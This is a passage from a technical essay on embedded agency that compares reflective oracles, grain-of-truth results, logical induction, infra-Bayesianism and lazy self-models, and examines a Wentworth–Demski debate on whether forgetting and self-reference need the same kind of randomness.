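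The paper also proves a partial converse. Given a finite list of questions and a limit on how often each machine consults the oracle, one can build a game whose Nash equilibria supply suitable answers. Any method for finding equilibria can therefore find the oracle's answers to those questions.

### The grain-of-truth problem

The players in these examples know each other's programs. Agents usually have to learn how others behave, and a Bayesian agent can be sure of learning this only if it gave the others' actual strategies some probability at the start. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth. They proved that if all the players in an infinitely repeated game are Bayesian and meet this condition, they eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium.

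But this condition is hard to satisfy. Each player needs a list of strategies that the others might use. If the others are Bayesian too, the list must contain the best responses to beliefs about the list itself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small list that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each strategy on the list cooperates until a given round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any beliefs about this list is also on the list. This is no longer true if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than anything it considers possible, so adding more strategies tends to produce best responses that are not on the list.

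Leike and colleagues instead use the class of all strategies that a machine can follow if it can flip coins and query one fixed reflective oracle. This class includes every computable strategy and a Bayesian mixture of the machines in the class. Without the oracle, machines that never print anything would leave gaps in the mixture's probabilities, but the oracle fills these gaps consistently. The class also includes best responses, because an agent can find the better of two acts by asking the oracle one question. An agent that considers the whole class therefore considers agents as powerful as itself.

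Randomness is essential here. Deterministic best responses always exist, but in general they aren't on the list, because an agent can't reliably detect a tie and break it by a fixed rule. John Nachbar had proved that no list can meet a certain set of reasonable-looking conditions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain which condition this list violates. Roughly, for every random strategy on the list, the list must also contain a deterministic one that only takes actions the random one might have taken. Their counterexample is a strategy that consults the oracle in round t about the t-th machine in a numbered list, then does the opposite of what that machine is more likely to do. Every deterministic machine therefore disagrees with it in some round. But the strategy is itself a machine on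 the numbered list, and in the round that matches its own number it has to choose at random, just like the machine that consulted the oracle about itself.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised another objection in 2001. If a small random amount shifts each payoff in Matching Pennies, the two options are almost never worth exactly the same to a player, so rational players don't randomise. They then either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that arbitrary real-valued shifts aren't possible within their class, which contains only countably many strategies. The oracle also influences the exact values in each player's beliefs, so it can make ties exact. This answers the objection, but the randomness is fragile, because an agent of this kind randomises only if its options are worth exactly the same.

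### Learning an unknown game

The 2016 paper presented convergence in known repeated games as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it neither stated nor proved this result quite correctly. Their paper supplies a proof and shows that players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, although the earlier paper had claimed they did. Convergence is surprising because a Bayesian agent never has to randomise. An agent that has seen its opponent choose rock most of the time should choose paper. But if both players keep learning, and their beliefs contain a grain of truth, their play eventually resembles an equilibrium, even if that equilibrium is random.

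Bayesian agents can do much worse if they don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example with Matching Pennies. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the time. The second could win every round by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern, but it started out almost certain that playing tails even once would end its rewards forever. It never tries tails, so it never discovers its mistake. The first player has a similar belief about departing from its own pattern.

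Thompson sampling avoids this. The agent draws one hypothesis about the world at random, giving each hypothesis the probability it currently assigns to it, and does what would be best if the drawn hypothesis were true. After a while it draws again. This makes it explore enough to correct a bad prior. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this, the probability that each is within any given small distance of its best response approaches 1. The result holds in any computable game, and the agents don't have to know that other agents exist.

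Thompson sampling randomises only the agent's actions, not its beliefs. The agent draws a hypothesis at random and acts for a time as if it were certain of it, which resembles having a randomised belief, but it keeps its full set of probabilities and updates them in the ordinary way.

### Computable only in the limit

No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, because a machine could run the program on a question about itself and then do the opposite of its answer. But Leike and colleagues show that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means a program can produce approximate answers to each question that approach the right one, though nobody can know when they are close enough.

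At stage k, the program has rounded answers to the first k questions. It runs the machines in those questions for k steps and checks whether the answers break any of the oracle's rules. If they don't, it adds another question and uses finer rounding. If it finds no acceptable way to continue, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. It returns to each question only finitely often, so every answer eventually settles, although one that has been stable for a million stages might still change.

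This is an improvement on AIXI. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI isn't limit-computable, although there is a limit-computable version that always comes within a small margin of the best possible result.

Leike and colleagues prove that an oracle that answers questions about what every machine prints doesn't also reveal which machines stop. If it did, a machine could use that information to work out the limit-computable oracle's answer about the machine itself and then do the opposite. Because the machine would be deterministic, the oracle couldn't avoid the contradiction by randomising. Randomness therefore keeps the oracle consistent partly by limiting what anyone can learn from it.

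Not all reflective oracles are limit-computable. For a machine that never prints anything, the rules allow any answer about how likely it is to print 1, so some reflective oracle assigns it a probability whose digits no program could approximate. We therefore have to choose an oracle, and all the agents have to use the same one. If the two drivers on the narrow road had different oracles, one might keep left and the other right, even though each oracle is consistent on its own. Wyeth and colleagues call this shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify. They speculate that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

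### Agents that predict their own actions

A reflective oracle also allows a version of AIXI whose environment can contain other agents that reason as well as it does. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) constructs this version by replacing AIXI's hypotheses, which are ordinary programs, with machines that can consult the oracle, and by letting the agent consult it too.

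But an agent can model its equals correctly and still treat its own actions as coming from outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* focuses on a variant of AIXI that predicts its actions together with its observations. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, also predicts its own actions. At each step it chooses the action that looks best if its later behaviour follows those predictions, rather than planning its future actions. Its inventors had assumed that the agent's real strategy is among those it considers possible, but hadn't given a class of strategies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct such a class.

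*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further by giving agents beliefs about whole universes, including themselves. An agent's own choice can then be evidence about what others will do. Suppose two copies of a program play a single prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If an agent thinks the other will match either choice with probability r, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r. Cooperating is better if r is above 5/7. For an exact copy r is 1, so the agent cooperates.

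Fallenstein and colleagues' agents would defect in the same game because they rate an act by what it causes, and defecting earns more whatever the other player does. A reflective oracle makes mutual prediction possible but doesn't determine which decision theory an agent should follow.

The 2025 paper argues that the similarity needn't be an extra assumption. Like AIXI, its universal agents give more weight to universes that shorter programs can describe. A program can describe two copies of an agent by describing it once and reusing the description, so universes with similar agents get more weight. The paper uses reflective oracles to ensure that these agents have a grain of truth, and proves that they approach what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best given its beliefs, including those about how its choices relate to other agents'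 choices. This guarantee is weaker than that of a Nash equilibrium, because an agent may be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Self-prediction makes an agent uncertain about itself, which is different from having a randomised belief. An agent that expects to cooperate with probability 0.8, for example, may not have finished deciding, and won't necessarily choose at random.

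### A market in sentences about its own prices

Logical induction handles self-reference with a deterministic algorithm. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. Its beliefs work like prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.70 means a probability of 70%. A theorem prover gradually establishes which sentences are true. The reasoner sets its prices each day so that no trader with a reasonably efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

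*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the market values each trader's holdings in every "world" that is logically consistent with the proofs so far, so these shares aren't simply bets on what the theorem prover will prove. If the theorem prover has proved that P and Q aren't both true, a share in P and a share in Q are together worth at most $1. Even sentences that nobody can ever prove or disprove can therefore have sensible probabilities, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation can add up to 1.

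The reasoner can also consider sentences about its own prices. For each day n, let χₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below p". It is true exactly when Pₙ(χₙ) < p, where Pₙ stands for the reasoner's probabilities on day n. The paradox-resistance theorem says that

Pₙ(χₙ) → p as n → ∞.

If p = 0.7 and the price kept falling to 0.6, the sentence would be true on each of those days. A trader could buy a share for $0.60 each time and earn $0.40 once the theorem prover proved the sentence. If the price kept rising to 0.8, the sentence would be false on those days, and a trader could sell shares for $0.80 that would turn out to be worthless. Either trader could make unlimited profits, so the price can't stay away from 0.7.

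The price can't stay on one side of 0.7 either. If it were always very slightly below, every one of these sentences would be true, and someone who bought a share each day would gain about $0.30 per share. In the long run the price has to move between the two sides, making some of the sentences true and others false. The forecaster who alternated between 50.01% and 49.99% also switched sides without tossing a coin.

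This works because the traders' orders have to vary continuously with the price, so a trader can't switch suddenly from buying everything to buying nothing when the price reaches 0.7. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees prices at which no trader's orders for that day can make a profit, whatever turns out to be true. The oracle's rules do contain a sudden jump, so it has to randomise at the threshold.

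A logical inductor's beliefs about its own beliefs are also roughly accurate. According to a theorem in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), if the probability it assigns to a sentence lies clearly inside some range, it becomes almost certain that the probability is in that range. For example, if it assigns a sentence a probability of 0.62, it will eventually be confident that this probability is between 0.60 and 0.65. The required margin shrinks over time, but the theorem does not cover probabilities right at the edge of the range, which is where the probabilities of the sentences χₙ stay.

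Unlike a reflective oracle, a logical inductor is computable, but the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The paradox-resistance theorem also gives no bound on how many days the price takes to get close to p. And a logical inductor sets prices but doesn't choose actions, so it has to be combined with a decision theory to describe a complete agent.

### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

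Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2020, starts from the problem that a small agent's hypotheses probably don't include the true world. It therefore allows hypotheses to be incomplete. In the world with seven switches outside the agent, a hypothesis might be that the first two switches are always in opposite positions, with no claim about the other five. This hypothesis is represented mathematically as the set of all probability distributions in which the first two switches always differ. The agent's list of hypotheses only needs to include a set that contains the true distribution, not the distribution itself.

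The agent rates each policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set, and chooses the policy for which this is highest. Suppose a bag contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which may be blue or yellow in any proportion. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3. A bet on blue might have no chance of winning, and neither might a bet on yellow. But an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between blue and yellow wins with probability

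½ × b/90 + ½ × (60 − b)/90 = 1/3,

where b is the number of blue balls. The mixture has a worst case of 1/3, though each of its parts has a worst case of 0. The usual argument against randomising assumed that a mixture is worth no more than the average of its parts, which isn't true for an agent that judges by the worst case. The coin is only useful if the contents of the bag don't depend on how it lands. If someone could fill the bag after seeing the toss, the worst case would be 0 again.

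The coin determines only the agent's bet, not its belief, which is the whole set of distributions.

Kosoy and Appel also found a way to describe worlds that depend on what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take an open box with $1,000 as well. Their hypothesis includes both possible predictions, but gives the agent an infinite reward if the prediction is wrong. The worst case is therefore a correct prediction, in which taking only the closed box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

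They proved that an agent can update these sets without going against its earlier plan, unlike the driver who wanted to change his mind at the junction. But for each distribution that remains possible, the agent must also record how much it expected to gain in the situations that the evidence has ruled out, because those expected gains still count towards the worst case of the whole plan. An agent that uses incomplete hypotheses to cope with its small size therefore has to remember extra information.

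### A map that contains itself

Wentworth's idea of a map that contains a pointer to itself relies on lazy evaluation, a programming technique in which a computer works out part of a structure only when something needs it. For example, a program can define a list as the number 1 followed by the list itself. The list never ends, but it takes up little memory, and the computer can easily find its hundredth item. But if we ask for the sum of all its items, the computer never finishes.

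An agent's model of itself could work in the same way. Suppose Emmy's map of her room shows a blue sofa and a drawer with the map inside. The entry for the map is a pointer back to the start. She can find the colour of the sofa on the map in the drawer, or on the map shown on that map, by following the pointer as many times as she needs. But she can't count the sofas on all the maps together.

Lazy evaluation requires neither chance nor an oracle, but some questions have no answer, and it also fails on many that do. If a quantity x depends on itself, the computer needs the value of x before it can compute x, so it loops forever. This happens for x = 1 − x, where x must be 1/2, for the traffic forecast x = 1 − 0.75x, where x must be 4/7, and for x = x, which any number satisfies. A reflective oracle would give a consistent answer in all three cases, but the lazy map gives none. Emmy may have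 no way to tell whether the computation will never finish or is just slow.

### Nobody chooses what to forget

All of these frameworks let an agent reason about a world that contains it, but they differ in how much computation they assume and in what the agent leaves out.

| Framework | Computation | What the agent leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracles, and the versions of AIXI that use them | An oracle that no program can compute exactly | Nothing it has observed |
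| Logical induction | Finite each day, but with no practical limit | Consequences it hasn't worked out yet |
| Infra-Bayesianism | No limit in the basic theory | Anything its hypotheses don't mention |
| Lazy self-model | Finite for any question it can answer | Calculations nobody has asked for |

None of these frameworks has the agent choose a fact to discard. The strategies that Leike and colleagues study can depend on everything the agent has seen and done. A logical inductor adds sentences to its market and never removes what the theorem prover has established. An infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses may ignore most of the world, but whoever writes the hypotheses decides what they ignore. A lazy map comes closest to saving effort the way a small agent must, since it postpones any calculation it doesn't need. But postponing a calculation isn't the same as forgetting, because the agent can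 still do it later.

An agent in any of these frameworks that rolled a red 3 and a blue 5 could therefore still work out that the sum was 8. To make it forget, we would have to let its observations affect what it does afterwards only through a memory S. The proofs about reflective oracles don't cover such an agent, because they assume that the agent remembers its whole history. An agent that doesn't can face the absent-minded driver's problem.

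## Whether forgetting and self-reference need the same randomness

In the comments under *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Wentworth brought up the two dice because he and Demski disagreed about probability. They agreed that an agent inside its world sometimes has to treat things as random, but Demski suspected that this randomness might be fundamentally different from ordinary uncertainty.

### One kind of probability or two

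Suppose a coin has landed under a cup. Emmy can't see it, so she gives heads a probability of 1/2, but she could find out by lifting the cup. The machine that asks a reflective oracle about its own output and then does the opposite also prints 1 with probability 1/2. In this case there is no hidden answer to find, because the machine would make any definite answer from the oracle false.

Demski had in mind cases like this, where an agent may have to treat something as random because it depends on the agent's own belief in a way that makes every definite belief wrong. Reflective oracles handle such cases with ordinary probabilities. Demski granted that this works to an extent, but said "it isn't obviously right". He thought self-reference might require a logic in which statements aren't simply true or false, so that beliefs would no longer be probabilities.

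Wentworth agreed that this was the right problem, but was more confident that the answer would look like probability. He thought an interpretation was missing. He didn't want to rely on either of two common ones, which treat a probability as a frequency over endless repetitions or as an agent's degree of belief, since a theory of embedded agents can't start by assuming agents with beliefs. His account would be about cause and effect, and would cover the mixed strategies of game theory as well as Emmy's coin. He admitted that these feel different, because a player randomises to confuse an opponent, whereas Emmy just lacks information. The dice seemed to connect the two cases, because the agent makes a random draw, as a player does, but does so only for reasons to do with information.

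In the dice example, the random draw comes first, and the agent is then left with ordinary uncertainty about a roll that doesn't depend on its beliefs. So a random draw can be useful without self-reference, but it doesn't follow that Demski's case is of the same kind.

They also disagreed about where to start. Wentworth expected a theory of maps that don't affect the world to lead naturally to a theory of maps that do. Demski thought this might work, but warned that leaving out self-reference makes many simplifications tempting. He gave two precedents in Wentworth's favour. Logical induction handled self-reference well once its inventors had found the right general requirements, and the philosopher Hartry Field began with vague words like "heap" and reached a theory of self-referential truth. But logical induction departs from Bayesian reasoning, and Field gave up classical logic. If Wentworth's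 approach succeeded in the same way, the resulting theory might not use ordinary probability.

### Single decisions or learning over time

Demski didn't expect the standard ideas of game theory to survive either. The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't explain how anyone finds one. A speaker on the podcast AXRP (2023) made a similar complaint, adding that game theory predicts little when a game has several equilibria. Demski thought a theory of learning would have to fill the gap. An agent with limited computing power can't expect to get any single decision right, so the most we can ask is that it improves over time.

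Wentworth instead imagined the universe as a giant circuit and the simplest agent as a finite piece of it that takes in information, calculates and produces one decision. Demski suggested thinking of an agent as more like a flow through a fluid. He doubted that anything could make even one intelligent decision unless some learning process had produced it.

Wentworth replied that people recognised that cats pursue goals, and worked out some of what cats want, long before anyone knew about evolution. He accepted that a full theory has to cover learning, but didn't expect anyone to get far with learning before they understood single decisions. Demski thought the cat example overstated the case, since cats don't get everything right on the first try. He also argued that researchers had already studied single decisions much more, so the easier discoveries were probably elsewhere. But he admitted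 that his own approach had a weakness, because theories of learning tend to describe the very long run and avoid finite problems. By the end, they were largely disagreeing about what to study first.

The choice affects how much randomness a theory needs, because repeated play can produce the frequencies of a mixed strategy without a random device. Suppose an agent and an opponent each choose Left or Right. The opponent pays the agent 3 if both choose Left and 1 if both choose Right, and the agent pays the opponent 1 if their choices differ. In equilibrium, each chooses Left with probability 1/3.

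The agent and its opponent could also play repeatedly, each making the best reply to how often the other has chosen Left so far. The agent chooses Left if the opponent has done so more than a third of the time. The opponent chooses Left if the agent has done so less than a third of the time. Neither randomises, but each chooses Left a third of the time in the long run. This follows from a theorem that Julia Robinson proved in 1951 for all two-player zero-sum games.

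This doesn't protect the agent from an opponent who can run its program. Although the agent's choices have the right frequencies, such an opponent can predict every one of them and win 1 in every round.

### An opponent who runs a copy

Wentworth's own test case has exactly this kind of opponent, and the same game shows how far his suggestion goes. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses Left. Its expected payoff is then

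3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 if the opponent chooses Left, and

−p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p if the opponent chooses Right.

At p = 1/3, both are worth 1/3. At any other p, one of them is lower, so 1/3 is the most the agent can guarantee itself.

The opponent sees which way the copy goes and chooses the other side. Under Wentworth's rule, the agent's action must carry no information about the copy's, so if they randomise, they must draw separately. If both used a pseudo-random generator with the same seed, they would always make the same choice, and the agent would lose 1 every time, whatever p is.

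If the agent and its copy make separate random draws, the agent's action carries no information about the copy's action, whatever the value of p. The agent's payoff still depends on p and on how much the opponent can find out.

| Chance of Left (p) | Payoff if the opponent runs the copy once | Payoff if the opponent knows p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
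| 1 | −1 | −1 |

Even the agent that always chooses Left meets Wentworth's condition, although it loses every time. Its action is fixed and therefore independent of everything, so watching the copy provides no new information if everyone already knows what the agent will do.

The middle column follows from p(1 − 2p) + (1 − p)(4p − 1) = −1 + 6p − 6p², which is highest at p = 1/2. So against an opponent who runs the copy only once, the agent does better by choosing each side half the time than by playing the equilibrium strategy. A single draw gives the opponent only weak evidence about p. If he ran the copy a thousand times, he would notice that it goes Left about half the time. He would then always choose Right, and the agent's average payoff would fall to 0.

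Independence alone therefore doesn't lead to the equilibrium. Adding the other half of the dice problem, in which the agent keeps as much information as it can, doesn't fix this in general. The nearest equivalent here would be to make the action as unpredictable as possible, which gives p = 1/2. That is the equilibrium in Matching Pennies, so the idea could seem to work if tested only on that game.

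The payoffs are missing. The agent gets p = 1/3 by assuming that the opponent knows p and maximising the smaller of 4p − 1 and 1 − 2p. This is the minimax rule, the standard way to solve a zero-sum game. Forgetting adds only the requirement that the opponent can't see the agent's draw.

Wentworth proposed to treat throwing away information as a move in the game, so that the agent would choose how to forget. The payoffs would then matter, and choosing Left a third of the time would be the best way to forget against an opponent who knows the agent's method. But the agent would have to solve this larger game, and if it did so by looking for a Nash equilibrium, the derivation would be circular.

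He also hoped that the derivation would need no other source of randomness. This looks hard, because the agent and the copy run the same program. Given the same inputs, they would forget the same things and make the same choice. Something has to differ between them, such as electrical noise in their circuits, and that is already a source of randomness. The dice agent likewise needed random bits to forget.

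An agent also doesn't always want to be independent of its copy. If the two drivers on the narrow road were copies, they would crash half the time with separate draws and never with a shared seed. Wentworth's own doubts about the rule were therefore justified.

### Getting forgetting out of a game

The connection is easier to make by starting with a game and deriving exact forgetting from it. Take the agent that tosses two coins and wants to forget their sum, and suppose a spy can read its memory. The agent wants to remember which coin landed heads if only one did, so it stores 0 after (0,1) and 1 after (1,0). It still has to decide what to store after (0,0) and (1,1).

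Once the spy has read the memory, he can make two $1 bets with the agent and choose his side of each. One is on whether the sum is 0 or 2, and is cancelled if it is 1. The other is on whether the sum is 1. Both bets were fair before the toss.

| Stored after (0,0) | Stored after (1,1) | Spy's average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | $0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | $0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 |
| 0 or 1, by a fair coin | 0 or 1, by a fair coin | $0 |

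If the agent stores 0 after (0,0) and 1 after (1,1), for example, it is recording the first coin. A spy who reads a 1 knows that the sum isn't 0, so he bets on 2. He wins half the time, and otherwise the sum is 1 and the bet is cancelled. The agent loses $0.50 a round on average under each of the four deterministic rules. It can avoid a loss only by using a fair coin after both (0,0) and (1,1), which is the rule for forgetting the sum exactly.

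The same holds for any fact Y. A memory is independent of Y exactly when nobody who reads it can expect to profit from bets on Y at the prior odds. Exact forgetting is therefore the best defence against a spy who may make any such bet. It works even if the spy knows the agent's rule, as long as he doesn't see the random draw. Foster and Vohra's forecaster needs the same secrecy to stay calibrated. The agent's later self is in the same position as the spy, so the agent must forget the draw too.

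This supports Wentworth's view that the randomness of forgetting and of games are related. But it makes forgetting a special case of game theory, whereas he hoped to derive game theory from forgetting. In the spy's game, the coin's odds come from bets at the prior odds. Games with different payoffs need different odds.

### Forgetting what you will do

Wentworth had another use for forgetting, which he took from Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019). A logical counterfactual is a question about what would follow if a fully specified program gave an output other than its actual one. Leong argues that such questions are about someone's knowledge more than about the world. If you know everything about an agent and its surroundings, only one action is consistent with what you know, so you have nothing to compare it with. You therefore have to forget something about the agent,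 or at least pretend to, until more than one action is possible.

His main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. One box holds $1,000. A perfect predictor has put $1,000,000 in a second box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box on seeing it full. Suppose you see the million. Since the predictor is never wrong, you must be about to take only the second box, and it seems pointless to ask what you should do. Leong has you forget both your decision and the sight of the full box. Two kinds of agent are then possible, and it is better to be the one that takes only the second box and gets $1,000,000 than the one that finds it empty and gets $1,000.

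Leong applies the same idea to an agent choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note. If the agent knows that it always takes the larger amount, it may be able to prove that it won't take the $5. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the agent could also prove that taking the $5 would earn it a million dollars. Some agents that reason by proof can go wrong in this way and take the $5. Leong's agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest at p = 0, so it takes the $10.

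Neither example needs a random draw. The agent with the two notes considers randomising but reaches a deterministic choice. With the transparent boxes, the decision settles whether the large box is full, so an agent that forgets its decision has nothing left to remember about that box. An agent that only pretends to forget can leave some of what it knows out of the calculation, so it doesn't have to hide anything from itself.

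A commenter on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* objected that forgetting "has so many free parameters" that it hardly simplifies the problem. An agent could forget many different things, and the choice matters. Suppose you will later be offered a choice between $1,000 and $2,000 if you take one box, or between nothing and $10,000,000 if you take both. If you forget that you prefer more money, you can't tell whether taking both boxes is worth $1,000 or $10,001,000. Leong avoids this by comparing whole plans, including the later choices. But a person had to look at the problem from outside to see that this was necessary, and the commenter pointed out that the agent lacks that perspective.

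Leong replied that deontology and virtue ethics also have many free parameters, and that his proposal was at a very early stage. He conceded that he had exaggerated slightly when he claimed that a criterion for what to forget would solve the problem. Wentworth's method also helps least here, because the difficulty is deciding what Y should be, and the method can only determine how many bits an agent can keep once someone has specified Y.

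The commenter also doubted that an agent has to forget anything before it can consider an action it won't take. If a perfect predictor only cooks you dinners it predicts you will eat, and it serves you one you dislike, you can infer that you will eat it. You should still be the kind of person who would refuse, because then the predictor would never serve you that dish. To see this, you have to consider refusing even though you "know" that you won't.

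Leong later criticised the idea himself. In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* (November 2019), he wrote that thinking in terms of erasure can be "incredibly misleading". Instead of having the agent forget that the box is full, he now preferred the weaker assumption that either you see a full box or the predictor is simulating you seeing one. He thought social convention, not mathematics, determines which assumption it is natural to relax, and if he is right, we can't work out what an agent should forget about its own choices by calculating bits.

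### Comparing the routes

The cases that do need a random draw differ in several ways.

| Case | What is drawn | Who must not see the draw | What fixes the odds | Is chance still needed if small errors are allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting the sum of two dice | A memory | The agent's later self | The prior for the dice | Much less: with a leak of 0.06 bits, a deterministic rule keeps 0.98 bits instead of none |
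| Learning with a few memory states | Whether to change state | Nobody | How strong and how rare the evidence is | Sometimes: with very rare events, deterministic rules do little better than guessing |
| The absent-minded driver | An action at each junction | Nobody | The payoffs | Yes: without it, his payoff falls from 4/3 to 1 |
| Calibrated forecasting | A forecast | Whoever controls the outcome | The forecaster's past errors | No, if nearly equal forecasts count as the same |
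| An opponent with a copy | An action | The opponent | The payoffs | Yes: without it, the guarantee falls from 1/3 to −1 |
| A reflective oracle | An answer | Nobody | Consistency | Yes: a definite answer can miss by 1/2 |

With the dice, the forecaster and the opponent with a copy, the method can be public, but the result of the draw must be kept secret from someone. Wentworth's idea of discarded information fits these three cases well. It doesn't fit the absent-minded driver, who would do just as well if other people watched him toss his coin at each junction. An agent with three memory states doesn't need secrecy either. So discarding information can't explain all the randomness that embedded agents need, even before we consider self-reference.

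The oracle is the closest to what Demski described. Its odds don't depend on evidence or payoffs, because its answers only have to be consistent with what the machines then do. Allowing a small error doesn't remove the need for randomness. If the oracle gives a definite "yes" about the machine that does the opposite of what the oracle says, that machine never prints 1, although "yes" means that it prints 1 more than half the time.

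But self-reference doesn't always lead to randomness, as the traffic forecast of 57% showed. The oracle has to randomise because its answer jumps at a threshold. What Demski called a different kind of probability may therefore come from the jump rather than from self-reference itself.

Wentworth's hope for a single account looks reasonable insofar as all six cases follow the ordinary rules of probability and the same noisy circuit could supply every draw in the table. But the odds have to meet different requirements in different cases, so a method that finds the right odds for forgetting the dice won't find them for the oracle or for the game with the copy.

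*Embedded Agency via Abstraction* also says that Wentworth wanted his theory to be computable, without oracles or theorems that prove something exists but don't show how to find it. Logical induction meets this condition, unlike reflective oracles, and needs no random draws. A theory of the kind Wentworth wanted might therefore never need the randomness that Demski found hardest to reconcile with ordinary uncertainty, which could narrow their disagreement. However, a logical inductor's beliefs about itself are reliable only in the long run.
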